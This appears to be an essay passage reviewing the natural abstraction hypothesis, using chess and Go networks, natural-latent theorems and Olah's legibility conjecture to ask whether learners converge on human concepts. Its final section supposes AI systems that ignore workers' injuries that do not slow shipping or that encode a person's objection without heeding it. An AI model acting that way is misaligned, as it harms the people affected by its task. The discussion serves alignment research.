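Chan, Lang and Jenner also identify the claim that any general learner can acquire a natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. Someone who has never seen snow, for instance, will learn the concept from a few examples. The evidence from games is mixed. Grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but KataGo kept losing circular groups even after training on many of them. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that KataGo is not a general learner.

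### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions one learner's concept must be a function of another's. They describe concepts as latent variables, quantities that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose a learner observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

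- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once the learner knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero. H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X, so either part is almost enough to determine Λ.

Suppose a coin lands heads 62% of the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation because anyone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. It also satisfies redundancy because each batch alone gives a good estimate of it, with a typical error of about 0.015. If each batch had only one flip, the bias would fail redundancy, because a single flip reveals very little about it.

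Even 1,000 flips are only enough to estimate a rounded version of the bias. For example, 0.61 and 0.63 both round to 0.6. But the rounded version no longer mediates perfectly, because the difference between 0.58 and 0.62 still affects both batches. The bias is therefore only approximately a natural latent, which Wentworth and Lorell say is usual in interesting cases.

Their central theorem is that a latent Λ satisfying mediation almost determines any latent Λ′ satisfying redundancy. This is because Λ must contain everything the two parts have in common, which includes anything that can be read from each part on its own.

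Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so a learner who has seen one has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up 6% of cases, and their majority is almost as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, a learner who knows the bias has at most twice 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

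Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each one's latents satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is approximately a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which together with mediation makes it natural.

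The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions. AlphaZero is much better than a person at predicting who will win a chess game, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the concepts that AlphaZero and people use to make that prediction. The theorem also does not prove that learners will represent natural latents at all. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent them.

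The theory also makes no definite predictions about chess until someone chooses X₁ and X₂. If they are two large batches of games, the value of a rook is much like the coin's bias, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. If they are the current position and the position ten moves later, material and pawn structure are good candidates for natural latents because they change slowly, while a mate threat is a poor one. But linear probes did badly on many of AlphaZero's pawn concepts and well on mate threats. This does not refute the theory, because a low probe score does not show that a concept is missing, and a different choice of X₁ and X₂ would rank the concepts differently.

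Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in 2023. In their example, two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right, so each particle's position reveals something about the other's. If the pair is instead described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the shared information disappears. Wentworth has replied that the local structure of the physical world favours dividing it by place. That argument is less helpful for chess, where a bishop can attack a square seven columns away. The 2025 paper still assumes that the learners agree on how to divide their observations.

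Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. In chess, for example, a position and the rules together determine who would win with perfect play, but in most positions no player can work it out. Likewise, two networks could contain the same concept in the information-theoretic sense even if no practical method could translate between them. *Natural Latents* does not resolve this objection, but it makes progress on another, that earlier theorems applied only to infinite limits, by giving explicit error bounds for finite cases.

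One of the 2023 critique's authors later reviewed it, stood by these objections, and noted that people now discuss natural abstractions much less. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the effort in this area at one to ten full-time researchers. Most of the relevant experiments therefore come from people who study neural networks for other reasons, as the AlphaZero researchers did.

### The argument from self-play

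These experiments support an argument that does not depend on the mathematics of natural latents.

1. AlphaZero never saw a human game.
2. Its network contains concepts that human players have.
3. If two learners have the same concepts and neither learned from the other, the cause must be something they share.
4. What AlphaZero and human players share is the game.

It follows that the game itself leads capable learners to these concepts.

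The claim that AlphaZero never saw a human game is secure, although people did choose its inputs and architecture.

Whether a network contains a human concept depends on whether it must use the concept or only hold enough information for a probe to recover it. Suppose a layer has one activation equal to material plus space and another equal to material minus space. In a position with 3 units of material and 1 of space, the activations are 4 and 2. A linear probe can recover material by averaging them, even though neither activation alone represents it. If later layers use only the first activation, the network is using the sum of material and space, which players have no name for. The interventions on Leela Chess Zero reduce this concern for a few concepts, such as a rook defending a square, but nobody has run similar tests on most of the concepts that probes found in AlphaZero.

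The weakest premise is that AlphaZero and people share only the game. Both also try to win and look ahead. And human minds helped shape chess itself. Players changed the moves of the queen and the bishop in the fifteenth century. People also tend to abandon games they cannot get better at, so chess may have survived partly because human concepts work well in it.

Researchers could remove this last influence by having a computer generate games with random rules. They would train a network on each game by self-play, and ask people to learn the same game without seeing the network's moves and then describe the concepts they came up with. If probes found these concepts in the network, centuries of selection by human players could not explain the agreement.

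Even if all four premises hold, some shared concepts are better evidence of convergence than others. The rules define check and checkmate, so a program can hardly learn to play well without representing something close to them. King safety, space and piece values do not appear in the rules, so finding them in AlphaZero is more informative.

Chess is small and exact, so there may be few good ways to summarise a position, and learners that agree in chess might disagree elsewhere. But if Wentworth is right that noise creates natural abstractions, learners should agree more about the physical world than about chess. So it is unclear whether chess makes convergence look more or less likely than it is.

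### The case for unfamiliar concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that an AI need not think in human concepts. A strong argument for this view starts from a point that Wentworth and Lorell credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. Self-play rewards a network only for its outputs, so it favours human concepts only if they make good outputs easier to produce.

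Human concepts also have to meet demands that do not apply to a network. A player can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and must be able to explain them to a student. This may be why the Hex network did worst on dead cells, which mainly help people simplify analysis. BT4 uses mostly different features for different lines of play, so it has less need for a small set of ideas that apply to every line.

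The evidence on whether different neural networks learn the same representations is mixed, according to Chan, Lang and Jenner. Image networks often develop similar features, but in one study of a mathematical task, networks with the same architecture learned different representations even when they received the same data in the same order. If nearly identical networks can differ this much, we should not assume that a network will learn the same concepts as a person.

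*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) also disputes the hypothesis, and its author acknowledges that it covers much of the same ground as an earlier post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. If the best summary of a domain depends on what the observer wants, learners with different goals should end up with different concepts. The chess experiments cannot test this, because AlphaZero and human players have the same goal. Researchers could test it by training a second network under the same rules but rewarding it for getting its own king checkmated. Both networks would need to know when a king is in danger, but the second might have no use for the usual piece values, since its strongest pieces could be a liability.

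Defenders of the hypothesis would have to specify in advance which concepts a task requires. Otherwise, they could explain any missing concept by saying the learner never needed it, and no experiment could count against the hypothesis. That explanation may be correct in a particular case, as it is for people who have no concept of snow because they have never seen it.

### Does legibility peak near human strength?

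A third view is that human concepts are a stage that learners pass through. In his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger attributes this conjecture to Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand because they have only a few coefficients. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and represent muddled versions of them. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example is that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Around human level, models start to become harder to understand again because their concepts, though still clear, become increasingly alien.

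The three views differ in what they lead us to expect as a network gets stronger.

| View | Approaching human strength | Beyond human strength |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Human concepts become easier to find | They remain, and people can learn most of the new ones |
| Yudkowsky's claim | No particular trend | No reason for human concepts to remain |
| Olah's conjecture | Features become clearer to people | Features stay crisp but become unfamiliar |

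The most relevant measurements come from AlphaZero's checkpoints. Many human concepts became much easier to decode around 32,000 training steps, as we would expect from both the natural abstraction hypothesis and Olah's conjecture. Later in training, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to decode, which looks like the fall Olah predicted.

But the probe scores may have fallen only because AlphaZero's concepts became more accurate than Stockfish's formulas, and those concepts could still be just as human. Concepts with exact definitions, such as forks and absolute pins, would make a better test because a stronger network couldn't improve on the definitions. If the probe scores for forks also fell as the network got stronger, Olah's conjecture would be a better explanation than flawed labels.

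It is also unclear whether any of these networks is far enough beyond human strength to be on the falling part of Olah's curve, because researchers probed them without the search that makes the full programs superhuman. If the networks alone play at about the level of strong people, they are near the top of the curve, where human concepts should be easiest to find. Finding those concepts in them would then be weak evidence about much stronger networks.

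Comparisons between engines also do not settle whether capable learners converge on the same concepts. Studies found human concepts at different depths in different networks, but the studies also used different probes, so playing strength is only one possible explanation for the difference.

Probes also test only for concepts that people chose to look for, while Olah's conjecture is about all of a network's features. A direct test would take Leela networks from beginner level to the strongest available and measure how well each plays against people without search. Researchers would fit the same kind of sparse dictionary to each network, using the same positions, and ask players to rate a random sample of features without knowing which network they came from. Lin and colleagues collected blind ratings of this sort, but only for BT4, so their results cannot show how the ratings change with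 playing strength.

The players who do the rating should also vary in strength. Hubinger suspects that Olah's curve falls only because the judges are unaided humans, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand stronger models. Comparing chess players of different strengths would be a simple version of this test. If beginners found features most legible in club-strength networks and grandmasters found them most legible in much stronger ones, the location of the peak would depend on the judge.

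### Agreement between networks that learned from human data

Outside games, the best-known claim of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that capable neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

Most of these networks learned from text and photographs made by people, so their agreement may reflect human choices about what to describe and photograph. For example, Li and colleagues warn that simple word counts already contain the map of countries and capitals, so two language models could both learn it from text. We could infer little from their agreement about learners trained without human data.

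Self-play networks could again serve as a control. To compare a self-play network with one trained on human games, researchers could find the k positions that each network represents as most similar to a given position and calculate

overlap = (number of positions in both lists) / k.

If each list has ten positions and four are in both, the overlap is 0.4. Researchers would average this over many starting positions, then compare the result with the overlap between the raw input and each network, and with the overlap between two self-play runs. If the overlap between Maia-3 and Leela-CF were nearly as high as the overlap between two runs of Leela-CF, human games would have had little effect on which positions the networks represent as similar.

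This comparison needs no concept labels, but it cannot show that two networks have the same concepts. Suppose one network stores material and space separately, and another stores their sum and difference. Distances between positions in the second network are √2 times those in the first, so each position has the same neighbours in both. The overlap is therefore 1, even though no activation in one network represents the same quantity as any activation in the other.

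Two learners could share the same model of reality and still use different concepts. For example, to get from atoms to temperature and entropy, a physicist has to choose how coarsely to describe a gas, and the best choice depends on what the physicist wants to predict.

### Beyond board games

AlphaZero learned about king safety because it helps win games. A system that learns without human data in a richer domain would also learn the concepts that help with its task, which may not include ones such as harm or consent.

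Suppose a system learns by trial and error to run a simulated warehouse and is rewarded for each parcel it ships. If injuries to workers don't affect shipping, a concept of harm would not improve the system's decisions, so training would not favor learning one. If each injury stops a conveyor belt for an hour, the system will benefit from predicting injuries. But it might group them with jammed belts as stoppages, and ignore a worker's chronic back pain because it never stops the belt. A probe for injuries could then score well even though the network's concept was quite different from harm.

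Consent is harder because it depends on what people know and want. Two sales can involve the same goods, price and signatures even though one of the buyers was deceived. A system gains nothing from distinguishing them if its task ends when the buyer signs, but it would benefit if it also had to predict complaints, cancelled orders and repeat purchases. Because consent affects many later events, it could be a natural abstraction for any learner that has to predict how people behave, but not for every learner whose actions affect people.

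The capture-the-flag agents learned to encode whether a teammate was holding the flag, which is some evidence that learners represent other agents when a task requires it. But an agent can encode who holds the flag without representing the teammate's goals.

Even a system that represents consent might not act on it. Maia-2 encodes threats when it predicts the moves of weak players who overlook them, and a system could similarly encode someone's objection without letting it affect the decision. Chan, Lang and Jenner make the related point that if human values were themselves natural abstractions, people could align an AI mainly by pointing it at concepts it already had. They add that if more ordinary human concepts were natural abstractions and values were not, the AI would be easier to understand, but people would still have to get it to pursue the right goals.

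Harm may also be more like Stockfish's threats score, which has hand-chosen weights, than like check, which has an exact definition. Learners might agree on the components of harm, such as injury, fear and loss of property, but weight them differently. KataGo's trouble with circular groups suggests that a system's concept of harm could also match human judgements in every ordinary case but fail in kinds of cases that were rare in its training.

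Researchers could test whether a concept depends on the task by training agents through self-play to trade in a simulated market. In one version, buyers would refuse to deal again with a seller who had deceived them about the goods, and in the other they would forget the deception. After training, researchers would show the same trades to the sellers' networks from both versions and probe the networks for whether the buyer knew what was being sold. They would then alter that encoding and see whether the sellers' offers changed. If only the sellers whose buyers remember encoded the buyer's knowledge, the concept would have come from the demands of the task, and a system trained on a task without those demands could not be expected to develop it.
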